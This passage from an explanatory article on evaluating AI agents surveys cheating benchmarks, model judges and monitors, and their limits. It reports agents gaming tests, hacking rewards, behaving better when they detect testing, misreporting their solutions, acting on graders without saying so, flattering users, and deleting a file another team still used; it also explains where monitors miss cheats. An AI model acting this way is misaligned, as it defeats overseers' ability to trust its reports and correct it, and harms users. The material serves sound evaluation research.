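The benchmark also covers behavior other than tampering with a score. In one scenario described by Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using. The agent failed to do what the user wanted, but this failure doesn't involve a reward learned from human preferences. Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately, so a low cheating rate doesn't rule out sycophancy like GPT-4o's.

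The differences between the top and bottom of the ranking are far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

A low rate can still mean many incidents, since an agent that cheated in 0.8% of real tasks would cheat in about eight of every 1,000. The rate could be higher or lower outside the 25 scenarios, because real tasks may be longer or create different incentives to cheat.

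Some models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as artificial. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

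This experiment took a few days and used a single, very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line may also have hinted that conduct mattered, and an honest but confused model could have used that hint too. The experiment still shows that one model's cheating rate can depend heavily on whether it has been told about a test. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave them the same score. Cheating rates therefore depend on the tasks as well as the model.

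### People, model judges and monitors

Checking a deployed model now involves many steps, and people do only some of them. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI lists automated evaluations, conversations with expert testers, safety tests, attacks by internal and outside testers on its most advanced models, and trials with a small number of users. It does not say what share of the judgements people make. During training, a program scores answers using the combined reward signals, so human judgement reaches the model mostly through ratings, example answers and decisions about which signals to use.

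Agents' work is particularly hard for people to check because a single run can include hundreds of commands. Developers and researchers therefore use other language models as judges, which assess a finished answer or run, and as monitors, which look for misbehaviour. How well judges and monitors work depends greatly on the material they are given.

Model judges can work very well on short programming problems. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by writing the expected test results into the program. They compared a model judge with hidden extra tests, a check for edited test files, and human review. The judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and the hidden tests added very little.

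Cheating is much harder to detect in long research tasks. Meta's HackBench, described in a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, contains 169 records of agents doing research. A typical record has more than a million characters. The average record includes 264 commands, usually only one of which is a cheat, and the judge has to identify which one. People checked all the correct answers, but researchers had inserted 128 of the cheats into normal runs.

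HackBench scores judges by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged commands that are really cheats) and recall $C$ (the share of cheats that the judge flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P+C}.$$

The best judge, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61, and all the others scored below 53. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 65 would mean that the judge missed about a third of the cheats and that about a third of what it flagged was not cheating. A judge might do better if it only had to detect whether a run contained any cheat.

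Human checkers also make mistakes. When peralice skimmed the runs in which an automatic grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the accusations looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program, rather than a human or automatic grader, can tell whether an agent used one. This gives reliable counts, but only for the built-in loopholes.

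Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which helps but misses cases where the model acts on a belief without stating it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues examined mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of runs, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of runs, then, the model must have aimed its final action at the grader without mentioning one. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also stresses the need for audits that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

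Monitors can look at the network's internal activity instead. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without cheating, so someone still has to check how that awareness affected its behavior.

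A monitor can select which runs people read. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a hack, and a monitor flags 90% of the hacks and 5% of the honest runs. People then read 585 runs instead of 10,000, though only 90 of those contain hacks. The other ten hacks never reach a person, and if developers also use the monitor's output as a reward, training will treat those ten as good behaviour.

Monitors built to catch cheating on tests also target different faults from those a preference-trained model might have. GPT-4o's flattery consisted of replies that many users liked, with no edited tests or forbidden commands. A model judge could have flagged the flattery only if someone had first told it to treat that kind of approval as a warning.
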